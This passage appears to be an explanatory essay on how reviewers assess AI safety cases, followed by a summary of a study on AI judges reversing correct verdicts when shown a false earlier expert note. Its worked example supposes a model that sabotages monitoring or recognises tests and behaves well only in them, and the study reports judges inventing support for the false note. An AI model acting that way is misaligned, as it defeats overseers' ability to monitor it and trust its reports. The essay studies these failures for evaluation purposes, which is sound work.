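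Eliminative argumentation, which Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein developed at Carnegie Mellon University, makes the author look for reasons why the case might be wrong. The author records each doubt, called a defeater, and then has to remove it with evidence or leave it visible as unresolved. Suppose a developer claims that a model won't sabotage its monitoring, because it didn't do so in 1,000 test runs. A reviewer could raise three kinds of doubt:

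- The claim may be false, because the model sabotages monitoring during longer tasks.
- The evidence may be faulty, because the logs missed some sabotage.
- The evidence may be accurate but fail to support the claim, because the model recognised the tests and behaved well only in them.

The number of doubts an author has removed is a poor measure of safety, because the author could remove nine trivial doubts and leave the one important doubt unresolved. Counting inconsistent items in ACH is a poor measure for the same reason.

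Assurance 2.0, a method from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, also includes recording doubts and assessing how well the evidence separates a claim from its opposite. If the model sabotaged monitoring in 1% of all runs, the chance of seeing no sabotage in 1,000 independent runs would be 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000, so the clean result almost rules out that possibility. But if the model recognises tests and always behaves well in them, a clean result is certain, just as it would be with a safe model. The likelihood ratio between those two possibilities is therefore 1, and another 1,000 clean runs wouldn't change it. The developer would need a different kind of test, such as one that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use.

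There is little evidence that these methods improve reviewers' judgment. Their supporters rely mainly on logical arguments and worked examples, and there appears to be no controlled trial showing that reviewers who record doubts judge AI safety cases more accurately. Similar methods have had mixed results in other fields. Arguing for a suspect's innocence helped O'Brien's students, but ACH didn't make British analysts more accurate. A developer who wants approval could also fill the record with doubts that are easy to answer, so people who really disagree should be able to add their own.

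Researchers could plant serious flaws in some safety cases, leave others sound, and randomly assign reviewers to use either recorded doubts or their usual method. They would have to count both missed flaws and false alarms.

### AI judges and a false earlier verdict

Developers increasingly use AI judges to decide whether another AI system has completed a task, because people can't check all the work. Some judges can run code or inspect files. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether this ability protects judges from being swayed by an earlier reviewer's opinion.

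The researchers used four AI judges and five sets of tasks with known correct verdicts. Each judge assessed each piece of work three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The judge then assessed the work again with a false note saying that an expert had reached the opposite verdict. The note led a judge to reverse up to 40% of its correct verdicts, although the judge could still check the evidence.

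The judges usually failed despite investigating. Brown and colleagues attributed 67% of the harmful changes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 75% for Claude Opus 4.7, to over-trust, in which the judge investigated and stated the right conclusion but then gave the verdict in the note. In other cases, judges invented support for the note or stopped at the first sign that it was right. AI systems, including Opus 4.7 itself, sorted the failures into these groups, so the percentages are less certain than the overturned verdicts.

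The two Claude judges changed correct verdicts more often when they had investigated for longer. The investigating may not have made them worse, since harder cases may both need more work and leave more room for doubt. Still, the result gives little support for simply telling such judges to investigate more. On four of the five sets of tasks, notes that wrongly recorded a failure did more damage than notes that wrongly recorded a success, so an AI judge with a mistaken predecessor may be more likely to reject good work than to approve bad work.

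Brown and colleagues call the behaviour "motivated deference", but the experiment doesn't show that the judges had a motive. Some deference to an expert is sensible. If a judge is right 80% of the time and an independent expert 90% of the time, the expert will be right in 69% of their disagreements on yes-or-no questions. Deferring is more clearly a mistake when the judge has found decisive evidence that the expert is wrong.

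The false notes also corrected some mistakes. They always contradicted the judge's first verdict, so they pointed to the right answer whenever the judge had been wrong. Brown and colleagues tested four remedies on Sonnet 4.6 and measured both effects. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows the minimum initial accuracy the judge needs for each remedy to do more good than harm when every note contradicts the judge.

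| Remedy | Correct verdicts made wrong | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | – |
| One-line warning about earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% | 58% |
| Advice drawn from the judge's past work | 8% | 13% | 63% |
| Checklist requiring evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% | 85% |
| Second check of "fail" verdicts | 16% | 29% | 33% |

For a judge that is right 80% of the time, the warning would preserve about 10 correct verdicts in every 100 cases and lose about 4 corrections. The checklist would preserve fewer than 2 correct verdicts and lose slightly more than 2 corrections. The balance could be different with real notes, because a competent earlier reviewer is more likely to contradict the judge when the judge is wrong. The researchers also knew what kind of note the warning had to counter when they wrote it, so it might work less well against a bias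 they had not anticipated.

The warning instructs the judge to discount the earlier verdict, and the checklist makes it collect evidence. None of the four remedies requires the judge to propose a rival interpretation. Researchers could test such a remedy by asking the judge, before it investigates, what it would expect to find if the note were right and if it were wrong. A useful remedy would reduce the harmful changes without reducing the corrections, which the warning failed to do.
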